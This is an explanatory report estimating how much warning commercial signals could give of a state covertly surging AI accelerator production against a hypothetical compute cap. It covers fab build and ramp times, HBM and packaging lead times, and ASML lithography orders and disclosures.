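# Commercial Warning Signs of a Surge in AI Accelerator Production

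## What a production surge is and what counts as warning

A production surge is a rise in the output of AI accelerators well above what an international agreement allows, or above what its parties have declared. An accelerator is a chip package built for training and running AI models. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, an accelerator launched in 2022. No international agreement of this kind exists today, but researchers have drafted several. Most of the drafts rely on some form of compute cap, a limit on the AI computing power that parties may build, hold or use for training. A state could try to break such a cap by manufacturing many accelerators quickly. Chip factories order machines, memory and materials well before they ship anything, so outsiders might notice the attempt early.

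### Why agreements would cap computing power

Stronger AI systems come from better algorithms and from more computation. Algorithms are ideas that an engineer can memorise and take elsewhere. Chips are expensive, specialised objects, and frontier developers need thousands of them, so inspectors can count them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their draft treaty on this difference in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a long halt to frontier AI. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban concentrations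 of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. An earlier paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, presents a draft treaty whose main provision is such a cap.

Rough arithmetic shows how a limit on training and a limit on holdings work together. An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two and a half weeks but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand would reach 10²⁴ in a month. An order for a thousand accelerators would also be hard to distinguish from the industry's ordinary orders, so commercial signs are of little use for detecting a small violation of a very strict cap. They become useful when a state wants hundreds of thousands of new accelerators, enough to overtake rivals who are keeping to the agreement.

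Caps on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a violator would need only a ninth of the hardware after two years. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates what fraction of a catalogue of past innovations developers could still have found under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The MIRI draft therefore restricts some research as well.

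These proposals also depend on breakout time, an idea from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb. *AI breakout time*, a forum essay from September 2026, applies the idea to an AI pause and proposes two to three years, because an estimated three years might turn out to be one. The essay measures the time to a dangerous AI system. Measured in hardware alone, breakout time runs from the decision to break the cap until enough accelerators are running for the forbidden activity. Under either definition, the agreement can deter a violation only if the other parties can respond within the breakout time.

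How much time they have may change while the agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier development while their stocks of hardware keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. Two years in, it would need only 5.74. In the worked example, cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring once the window for a response falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the decimals are not meaningful. In this model the window shrinks because hardware accumulates during the pause, which is an argument for capping production as well as use.

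### New chips and existing chips

Forbidden compute can come from new chips or from existing ones that only need to be switched on or diverted from a permitted use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat these as separate enforcement problems and think the first is solvable today, because few factories can make the chips and governments could, in the worst case, halt production altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) also rates tracking new production as considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise prefer tracking chips and their narrow supply chain to hunting for secret data centres.

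Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and identified the companies that own 15.7 million of them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China; the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. No treaty requires anyone to declare their chips, so these are not necessarily hidden.

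Rodriguez and Cox give a more reassuring figure in their account of Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified US–China pause. They write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that their owners could declare. Even if that is right, and the same share holds for chips as for compute, the remaining 1% is about 200,000 chips.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips would remain a concern even if new production soon dwarfed them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also concede that existing chips might make breakout time too short. They suggest that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain. This estimate is a judgement, not a calculation, but it shows how much breakout time depends on the existing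 stock. A state that diverts chips it already owns places no orders with memory makers and builds no factory, so it produces none of the commercial signs of manufacturing. It could also start work on diverted chips while new ones are still in production.

### The parts of an accelerator

An accelerator has four main parts. The logic die does the arithmetic; a fab (a chip factory) prints many of these dies at once on a silicon wafer. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit beside the die and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring that carries signals between them. The package substrate, a layered board under the interposer, spreads the tiny connections far enough apart to attach to an ordinary circuit board. Advanced packaging joins these parts into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, calls its version CoWoS.

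Most of these parts have very few suppliers. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging of frontier accelerators, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Three firms make HBM for frontier accelerators, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The interposer largely comes with the packaging process, so TSMC dominates its supply too. Package substrates have somewhat more suppliers, mostly in East Asia, with Ibiden of Japan and Unimicron of Taiwan among the larger ones.

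Further upstream, only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and only Carl Zeiss makes their optics. *AI breakout time* puts ASML's output at about 60 EUV machines a year and their price at $200 million to $400 million each, but gives no source for either figure.

Orders are informative because only a handful of suppliers make the main parts. An H100 contains one logic die and five working stacks of HBM on one substrate, so a million packages of that design need five million stacks and a million substrates, plus an allowance for spoilage. Since one part can't replace another, a very large order reaches these suppliers in roughly predictable proportions. If they are already busy, their other customers notice delays.

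An order for HBM is a stronger sign of a surge in accelerator production than an order for an EUV machine, because HBM goes overwhelmingly into accelerators and similar data-centre chips, while an EUV machine may just as well be used to make phone processors.

The argument is weaker for a state with its own suppliers. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, already makes accelerator dies for Huawei with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and a contract between two domestic firms need not appear in trade statistics. A state that already has a known fab also does not need a secret one, because it could run the known fab harder and misreport the output. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that a covert fab cannot make frontier chips today because such plants are too big and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true in the coming years.

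### Warning time

Spotting a surge helps only if there is time left to respond. The months available are a subtraction:

**W = L − R**

W is the warning time. L is the lead time from the step that leaves a sign to the first usable accelerators that depend on that step. R is the recognition lag, the time between the sign's appearance and when observers correctly identify it as evidence of a surge.

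In an invented example, a government secretly decides in January to triple its output of accelerators. In March one of its firms signs a contract for extra HBM, and the first accelerators with that memory will run the following March, so L is 12 months. In May the memory supplier reports an unusually large prepayment, which analysts attribute to ordinary demand. In August customs records show packaging machines going to an undeclared plant, and observers put the two facts together. R is therefore five months, and W is 12 − 5 = 7 months. If the customs records had come out three months later, W would have been four months.

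W does not depend on the date of the original sign. Suppose the sign appears at time *s*, observers recognise the surge at time *r*, and the first accelerators run at time *f*. Then L = *f* − *s* and R = *r* − *s*, so W = L − R = *f* − *r*. A very early sign, such as an order for lithography machines, increases W only if it helps somebody recognise the surge sooner. If observers cannot tell the order from normal expansion until packaging orders arrive two years later, those two years do not add to W. If they recognise the surge only after the first accelerators are running, W is negative.

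The count stops at the first usable accelerators, but a violator needs a great many, so the real deadline may be some months later. However, governments have to spend part of W confirming the finding and agreeing what to do. In Gan's model, the response window is similarly the catch-up time minus an implementation delay.

L is uncertain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the time needed to produce AI chips domestically, or to build a data centre, among its open research questions. No cap is in force and there are no past violations to measure, so any figure for W has to come from industry lead times, comparable cases or models.

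### Why a sign is not proof

A contract for HBM shows that somebody could make more accelerators next year, but not that anyone will break a rule. The buyer may cancel, or may be replacing worn-out chips. Most importantly, the new accelerators may be legal, depending on what the agreement caps. The MIRI draft allows new production as long as the chips go into monitored facilities, so even a steep rise in output would not violate it if inspectors could account for every unit.

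Some proposals would make the signs even harder to read. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from October 2026 to stop making training-capable chips for perhaps ten years and to produce inference-only chips instead, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Fabs would stay busy, and an outsider who saw wafer or memory orders rise could not tell from the orders alone which kind of chip they were for.

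Proving a breach takes a different kind of evidence. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. In the low-tech version described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), inspectors visit data centres and count the chips, perhaps on the model of the START nuclear treaties. A commercial sign can justify sending those inspectors or asking a government to explain an order, but it cannot replace the count, because a large order may only reflect a company's growth.

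There is currently no global cap for a production surge to breach. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the September 2026 summit in Washington produced a channel for AI incidents and a planned dialogue, and that Trump told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November the two presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement. At the end of that month, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* described Dario Amodei's outline for frontier AI legislation and a congressional bill to ban superintelligence. Both proposals concern American law and would not set a global cap.

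Today, investors and export-control officials read these signs for their own purposes. An investor who learns that HBM orders have doubled wants to know whose revenue will rise. An American official wants to know whether restricted technology is reaching China. The United States limits China's access to advanced chips, though VOA reports that it has licensed some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. Neither the investor nor the official has a declared production figure to compare the orders with. A cap with declarations would supply one, and only then could an observer call a rise in output a surge in the strict sense.

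## How long it takes to turn a decision into running accelerators

Lead time depends mostly on what a state already has when it decides to break the cap. A state with only a plot of land must put up a building, fit out a cleanroom (the hall with filtered air where the machines stand), and install and test the machines before it can start its first wafers. A state with a working fab can skip those steps by switching it from phone processors to accelerators. Both must then process the wafers, make the memory, package and test the parts, build them into servers and install the servers in a data centre.

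### Building the fab

Between 1990 and 2020, the average new fab took 682 days, about 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. VerWey (2021) calculated this in *No Permits, No Fabs* from roughly 635 projects in an industry database. Japan was fastest at 19 months and South-East Asia slowest at 26. In the decade to 2020, the average was 21 months in Taiwan, 22 in China and 30 in the United States, where construction had slowed considerably.

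These averages are measured from the start of construction, so they leave out permits and site preparation. They also mix advanced fabs with many that make simple chips. The Chinese figure is a poor guide to how fast SMIC could build, because foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs in China.

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman C.C. Wei gave longer times for an advanced fab. He said construction takes two to three years and the ramp, in which a fab raises its output and yield (the share of chips that work) to normal levels, takes another one to two. Wei was answering a question about a would-be competitor, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedule supports him. The company could not meet demand for its 3-nanometre chips and was trying to build faster, yet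 it scheduled volume production at its three additional 3-nanometre fabs for the first half of 2027 (Tainan, Taiwan), the second half of 2027 (Arizona) and 2028 (Japan).

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. Construction began in March or April 2021 and ended in July 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Completes Construction of 5nm Fab 21 in Arizona*. The company began installing production machines that December, as Shilov (2022) reported in *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans*. Commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to Focus Taiwan. That was about four and a half years after the announcement and about three and a half years after construction began, a year longer than VerWey's American average.

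The second Arizona fab shows how far an announced date can slip. In December 2022 TSMC (2022) said that construction had started and that the fab would begin making 3-nanometre chips in 2026. By April 2026 the building was complete, but the company did not expect volume production until the second half of 2027. The expected start had therefore slipped by at least seven months, and possibly by almost two years.

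TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, has been in volume production since the end of 2024, according to Futu's (2025) summary of an earnings call. The plant makes image sensors and other specialised chips, so it is weak evidence of how quickly Japan could build a fab for accelerators.

None of these dates gives the technical minimum. Wei told analysts in July 2026 that the schedule for further Arizona fabs would depend mostly on the market and customer demand. A government that had decided to break an agreement would not wait for customers, and it could waive its own permits. It would still need experienced builders and many machines. TSMC has both, and it takes at least two years to build a fab.

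### Installing the machines and ramping up

In Arizona, getting the machines ready for production took longer than constructing the building. Builders finished the shell in about 15 months. The first production machines went in five months later, and commercial production began 22 to 24 months after that. Engineers have to connect each machine to power, gases, cooling water and exhaust, calibrate it, and run test wafers until the chips meet their specification, a process called qualification.

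Some of the delay comes from the number of machines a fab needs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* cites a University of California, Berkeley, estimate that a fab starting 50,000 wafers a month needs 50 lithography machines, 40 etching machines, 30 deposition machines and 18 ion implanters, plus equipment for cleaning and inspection. Each wafer passes through every type of machine repeatedly, so the line cannot finish a chip if any one type is missing or out of tolerance.

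A violator could start producing accelerators before a fab reached full capacity. TweakTown's *TSMC's semiconductor foundry in the United States will begin trial production* described a plan for small-scale production in Arizona in the first quarter of 2024, with capacity for 4,000 to 5,000 wafers a month. That would have been 13 to 15 months after the first machines were installed. This is a small quantity for TSMC, but each wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of an H100's. 4,000 wafers would therefore yield 120,000 working dies a month if half of the dies worked, and 24,000 if only one in ten did. A commercial chipmaker would lose money if only one in ten worked, but a government might accept the loss.

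Even after the official start of production, the first chips take months to appear. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume manufacturing in the fourth quarter of 2025. It was absent from the company's breakdown of wafer revenue for the first quarter of 2026 and made up only 3% in the second, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The official date therefore seems to be closer to when the first wafers enter the fab than to when finished chips leave it, so any estimate of when chips will appear has to add the time a wafer spends in the fab.

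All of this assumes that the chipmaker already has a manufacturing process that works. Wei estimates that developing a new one, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. A state in a hurry would copy a process it already runs, as China could do with SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process.

### Processing the wafers

A fab builds up a chip in layers. For each layer a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer through a mask, a master template for that part of the design, and other machines then etch, coat or treat the surface. An advanced process can take 600 to 1,000 steps or more. Engineers estimate the total time, known as the cycle time, by multiplying the number of mask layers by the average number of days per layer:

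**cycle time = mask layers × days per layer**

Semiconductor Engineering gives 80 to 85 layers for a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV machines, and 1 to 1.5 days per layer for an average fab. For 80 layers:

- at 1 day per layer, 80 × 1 = 80 days, or 2.6 months
- at 1.5 days per layer, 80 × 1.5 = 120 days, or 3.9 months

The best fabs managed 0.8 days per layer, which would bring the total down to 64 days.

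These figures date from before chipmakers used EUV in production, but they remain a fair guide to SMIC, which still works without it. EUV needs fewer passes to print the finest layers, and an ASML manager expected it to save at least a month at 7 nanometres. But newer chips have more complicated structures, and the cycle time has stayed long. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives 120 days as typical for a 2-nanometre chip. As a rough check, TSMC held 87 days of inventory at the end of June 2026. That figure includes raw materials and finished goods as well as wafers in progress, but it is roughly consistent with wafers spending about three months in the fab.

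Waiting for busy machines makes up the largest part of the cycle time. Under Little's Law, cycle time in months equals the number of lots in progress (a lot is usually 25 wafers) divided by the number started each month. In an example from Semiconductor Engineering, a fab with 12,000 lots in progress that starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months. If it could keep that pace with only 8,000 lots in progress, the cycle time would fall to two months.

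Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, claims it can cut the cycle to 50 days by processing wafers one at a time at every step, and to 15 days for urgent "hot lots". It plans to start mass production in 2027, so it has not yet demonstrated either figure at scale. Hot lots are fast because they skip the queue. A state could use them to get a first batch of accelerators early, perhaps to test a new design, but not to speed up a whole surge, because if every lot had priority, they would all have to wait for each other again.

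A new design also needs a new set of masks. At 10 and 7 nanometres, mask makers expected each mask to take about nine and a half days. They can work on several at once, and the fab can begin the early layers before the last masks arrive, so making the masks probably adds weeks rather than months. Repeating an existing design avoids this delay.

### Memory, packaging and servers

HBM takes longer to make than the logic die. In *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce puts the time from the start of the wafer to final packaging at more than two quarters, which is one and a half to two months longer than for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs.

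The extra time goes into preparing and stacking the memory chips. A conference presentation by Hsu (2025) describes the steps. The manufacturer etches holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). It adds wiring and small solder bumps, glues the wafer to a temporary carrier, grinds the back thin and puts bumps on that side too. Then it removes the carrier, stacks the chips and seals them in resin. One stacking method presses and heats each layer separately at more than 300 °C, which takes longer than melting the solder in a single pass.

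A manufacturer new to HBM needs more time. I-Connect007's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges* reports that yields for earlier generations took two quarters or more to stabilise. Customers then test the memory for about two quarters before accepting it, according to TrendForce's *Manufacturers Anticipate Completion of NVIDIA’s HBM3e Verification by 1Q24* (2023). A government could accept poor yields and shorten the testing, but there would be more failures once the servers were running. It would still need the equipment, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* identifies the machines for TSVs as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory production to HBM.

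Packaging can begin only when both the dies and the memory are ready. It is reasonable to assume that packaging and testing take one to two months, and that assembling and installing the servers takes another one to two months. Neither range comes from published figures, unlike the times for wafers and memory.

Either step can take much longer if capacity is short. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Under those conditions, extra logic dies would have to wait for packaging unless a government took lines away from other products. Servers also need a building with power and cooling, and a state without one could not run its accelerators even if they were finished. TSMC checks the progress of its customers' data centres, down to the racks, to make sure that its chips will not end up in storage.

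### The critical path

Many of these steps can run at the same time. A state can order machines while it is still pouring concrete, and build a data centre while the fab processes wafers. The lead time is therefore the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order.

In a working fab, the memory takes longest to make. HBM takes at least six months and logic dies take three to four, so the dies could start two months after the memory without delaying anything. Packaging, testing, assembly and installation add two to four months, bringing the total to at least eight to ten months. If the state already has enough HBM, the total depends on the logic dies instead and falls to between five and eight months.

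If a new fab is needed, it must be built and then equipped with machines. Making the dies, packaging them and installing the accelerators adds another five to eight months. Making HBM and preparing a data centre add no further time, because both can be done while the fab is being built and equipped.

| Starting point | Months until production can start | Months from then to running accelerators | Total in months |
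|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 21–44 | 5–8 | 26–52 |
| Finished building, machines ready to install | 13–24 | 5–8 | 18–32 |
| Working fab, HBM still to be made | 0 | 8–10 or more | 8–10 or more |
| Working fab, HBM in store | 0 | 5–8 | 5–8 |
| Logic dies and HBM both in store | 0 | 2–4 | 2–4 |

The low end for bare ground uses VerWey's average for Taiwan in the decade to 2020, and the high end uses the first Arizona fab. Both count from the start of construction, which in Arizona came about 11 months after the announcement. For a finished building, the low end is the time to TSMC's planned pilot run in Arizona, and the high end is the time to the actual start of commercial production there. The totals are calculations from industry lead times, and nobody has tested them on a state trying to break a cap.

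### Starting from a building or a working fab

An empty fab building, or shell, shortens the lead time by a year or more and is relatively cheap to keep. VerWey puts the shell at 20 to 40% of the capital cost of a new fab, with most of the money going into machines. A state could therefore build shells openly, as normal industrial policy, and leave them empty. However, a state that ordered the machines only after building the shell could lose most of the time it gained, since Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter* (2026) describes customers placing lithography orders for 2028.

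A working fab can also make more advanced chips without new construction. TSMC is converting machines in Tainan from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production and shifts work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. ASML sells upgrades that let installed lithography machines process more wafers per hour, and Tom's Hardware notes that these upgrades add capacity much faster than new machines or new fabs.

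Redirecting a fab is simpler still if it already makes the right kind of die. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that SMIC could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Only a small share of its capacity went to Huawei's Ascend accelerators, because phone processors are smaller and yield better. They calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of that capacity for them. Chinese phone companies could keep buying their processors from TSMC in the meantime. The first extra dies would come out one production cycle after the switch, or about three to four months later.

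In September 2025, Patel and his co-authors forecast that CXMT, China's main memory maker, would produce about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C accelerators. With unlimited HBM, they forecast more than five million. These analysts argue for tighter export controls, and their priority is keeping the controls on HBM. Still, CXMT had not yet installed the equipment to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM, so a Chinese surge that began then would have run short of HBM long before logic dies.

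Nvidia's H20, an accelerator designed to comply with American export rules for China, is an example of a restart. In April 2025 the United States banned its sale to China, and Nvidia cancelled its orders and gave up its production slots at TSMC (TrendForce, 2025). By the time the United States reversed the ban in July, TSMC had moved the lines to other customers' chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that making new chips from scratch could take nine months, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. By the end of July Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s (Evertiq, *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips from TSMC due to China demand*, 2025).

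Huang's nine months was a forecast for the whole chain, with no breakdown by step. It agrees well with the eight to ten months calculated for a working fab that needs new memory. Nvidia also had to rejoin the queue at TSMC, which a government that controlled its own fab would not have to do.

Nvidia later restarted another product, the H200, after halting production in 2025. On 17 March 2026 Huang told journalists that the company had received export licences and taken orders from China. Reuters reported that the restart had begun several weeks earlier. Several weeks is a noticeable part of an eight-month lead time, though it matters little over the life of a new fab.

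The fastest route is to start with parts that have already been made. Nvidia's stock of H20s in 2025 included unpackaged chips, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and that China bought 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C accelerators. Huawei was already using up both stocks in 2025. A state that kept such parts in reserve would only have to package, test and install them, and it would have ordered the wafers and memory long before it decided to break the cap.

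## Orders for lithography and other chipmaking machines

A state without a reserve of parts or enough fab capacity has to buy chipmaking machines. Lithography machines are the obvious ones to watch. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which cost around €240 million each. Chipmakers order them long before they can use them, so an order is one of the earliest commercial signs of a surge. But orders are hard to see from outside, because ASML stopped publishing the value of its new orders in 2026.

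### ASML's output in late 2026

In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines, compared with the 44 that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. It also expected to ship about 130 immersion machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine. The company planned to raise both figures by 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* converts the percentages into machines:

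| Year | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (expected) | 65 | 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 170 |
| 2028 (under study) | 110 | 220 |

ASML has been changing these plans every few months. In April, it was promising at least 60 EUV machines for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). By October, even the July plans looked too small. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that customers wanted to place orders for 2029 and sometimes 2030, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears AI spending boom is running out* (2026). ASML is building a large new site in Eindhoven but will not finish the first phase until 2029.

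ASML has not yet accepted the orders for 2029 and 2030. Finance chief Roger Dassen said he did not want to fill those years with early customers and then have to turn away a later one, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). The same article reports that ASML is considering adding perhaps a dozen EUV machines to the 110 for 2028.

Capacity grows more than the number of machines does, because newer models are faster. In the July call with analysts, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Dassen estimated that 30% more EUV machines in 2027 would increase wafer capacity by about 45%.

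### Queue time and build time

Customers who order an EUV machine wait in a queue and then wait for ASML to build it. Dassen told journalists in July that building one had taken about 22 weeks a few quarters earlier and that ASML was working towards 15 or 16, according to *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen*, by the Dutch news agency ANP. Much of the factory work is testing, and he thought ASML could shorten the tests without harming quality. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, the build time runs from the start of production in ASML's cleanrooms to shipment, so it excludes the time suppliers need to make the parts.

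The time needed to build a machine is falling from about five months to about three and a half, but orders wait in the queue for much longer. A chipmaker that ordered in October 2026 for delivery in mid-2028 would wait about 20 months, and the machine would be under construction for only the last four.

A faster build therefore saves each customer little time, but it lets ASML make more machines in the same building, which is the main benefit. Cutting the build time from 22 weeks to 15.5 raises the number of machines a cleanroom bay can build in a year from 2.4 to 3.4. ASML is also moving prototypes and research machines out of its bays, and Fouquet said the company could make both 30% increases within its existing buildings.

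The queue used to be shorter. Sterling reported for Reuters in January 2025 that ASML took about six to 18 months to fill a new order. Dassen said in July 2026 that ASML had gone many years without receiving significant orders two years ahead.

### What outsiders can see, and when

Only ASML and the chipmaker see their negotiations, but ASML learns a great deal from them. Chipmakers share forecasts that run several years ahead, and ASML was studying an output of 110 machines for 2028 before it had orders for that many. "We know ... what their building plans are," Dassen said in Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*, referring to customers that include Terafab, the chip factory Elon Musk plans to build in Texas. Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment* (2026) reports that Terafab will receive its first EUV machine in mid-2027,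 so the public knew about this buyer at least eight months before delivery. However, a government planning to break an agreement would not promote its project openly the way Musk does.

Customers make a down payment when they order, and ASML now asks for sums that Dassen called "enough to hurt" if the customer cancels. This makes a commercial order a more reliable sign of real plans, since a chipmaker has less reason to reserve machines it may not need. A government, however, might accept losing a deposit to keep its options open.

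ASML published the total value of its new orders every quarter through the end of 2025. ASML (2025) reported €5.4 billion for the third quarter of that year, including €3.6 billion for EUV. ASML (2026) reported €13.2 billion for the fourth quarter, including €7.4 billion for EUV, and a backlog of €38.8 billion. Those were the last regular bookings figures. heise online's *Lithography systems* noted their absence in April 2026, and they were still missing in July. "We're not sharing order intakes," Dassen told an analyst who asked how much of 2028 ASML had already sold.

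ASML still describes its order book in words rather than numbers. In a July interview published by ASML (2026), Fouquet said the company had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. Outsiders can conclude from this that demand is strong, but they can't tell whether one customer has ordered ten more machines than it needs.

An order for ten EUV machines might have gone unnoticed even in ASML's old figures for new orders. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said the company stopped publishing them because they were too "lumpy". New orders jumped from €2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to €7.1 billion in the fourth, probably because of when TSMC placed its orders. In the third quarter of 2026, ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each. Ten machines would cost €2.4 billion at that price, about half of the 2024 jump.

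Down payments are also hard to identify in ASML's cash balance. Its cash and short-term investments fell from €8.4 billion to €7.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 despite very strong orders, partly because it spent €1.1 billion on its own shares.

Once ASML has delivered a machine and booked the sale, the revenue appears in its quarterly results, which come out about two weeks after the quarter ends, so the delay is between two weeks and three and a half months. The results divide equipment sales by country. Of the total of about €8.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 32% went to Taiwan, 31% to South Korea, 23% to China and 13% to the United States.

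How noticeable ten extra machines would be depends on where ASML delivered them and how quickly. Delivering all ten to the United States in one quarter would more than triple ASML's sales there, from €1.1 billion to €3.5 billion. Delivering them to Taiwan over a year would add €600 million a quarter and raise Taiwan's share from 32% to about 37%, an increase analysts could easily attribute to the timing of deliveries. The figures also do not identify the buyer, and Taiwan has both logic and memory fabs, so the machines could be for either.

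Customs data can arrive sooner, because many countries publish monthly trade totals for chipmaking machines under heading 8486 of the international tariff code. Every EUV machine for a fab outside the Netherlands crosses the Dutch border, and one machine can noticeably raise the monthly imports of a country that buys few of them. But the heading covers many kinds of equipment, and public statistics usually break down trade by country rather than by company. Machines that never cross a border, such as a Japanese etching machine for a Japanese fab, do not appear.

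When a sale needs an export licence, the licensing government learns of it before shipment and usually learns the buyer's name and address. Licensing offices rarely publish such details, so an international inspectorate would need the government to share them. The inspectorate would also have to trust that government, which could itself be planning the surge.

### Etching, deposition and inspection

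A large fab needs dozens of etching and deposition machines as well as lithography machines, so a new production line should lead to orders at several equipment makers within a year or two. A rise in orders for only one type of machine may have a more ordinary explanation, such as replacing old equipment.

The main suppliers besides ASML are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, all of which also report sales by region. Several of them compete in etching and deposition, so a buyer can make a large order less noticeable by dividing it among them. Inspection orders have a further weakness, because sales can grow even if the number of wafers does not. ASML, which also sells inspection machines, reports that chipmakers are checking their wafers more often as chips become more complicated.

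Etching and deposition orders are most useful as a warning sign at a fab without EUV machines, such as SMIC's. DUV machines cannot print the finest layers in one exposure, so the fab divides the pattern into several exposures and does extra etching and deposition between them. Fouquet pointed out in July that when a chipmaker replaces this method with a single EUV exposure, part of its spending moves from other machines to lithography. A surge at SMIC would move spending the other way, because each wafer would need more etching and deposition.

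Chinese companies also make these machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional body that favours tighter export controls, names Naura and AMEC among the Chinese suppliers of etching, deposition and cleaning equipment. It judges that Chinese suppliers still lag foreign leaders in most of the categories needed for frontier chips. As they improve, more of the orders for a Chinese production surge would go to domestic suppliers, and those orders would not appear in foreign suppliers' accounts or customs data.

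### How a long cap would change the warning

If a cap lasted for years, chipmakers would need fewer machines for accelerators, and ASML would probably clear its backlog. A large order would then be easier to notice. Ten EUV machines are about 15% of ASML's expected output in 2026. If output fell to a hypothetical 20 machines a year under the cap, ten more would be a 50% increase.

The order would also come closer to the first accelerators. If the building is finished, it takes 18 to 32 months to go from installing machines to running accelerators, as calculated earlier. In the 2026 market, waiting in the queue and building the machines add about 20 months, for a total of 38 to 52. Without a queue, building the machines adds only about four months, for a total of 22 to 36.

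This loss of 16 months matters only to people who can see the order when the customer places it, such as ASML's staff or an inspector with access to its books. Someone who relies on sales by country learns about the machine after delivery, whether or not there was a queue. That person has 14 to 31 months of warning at best, if they recognise the surge as soon as the results come out. An agreement could give inspectors the earlier date by requiring ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, to report every order with the buyer and the intended fab.

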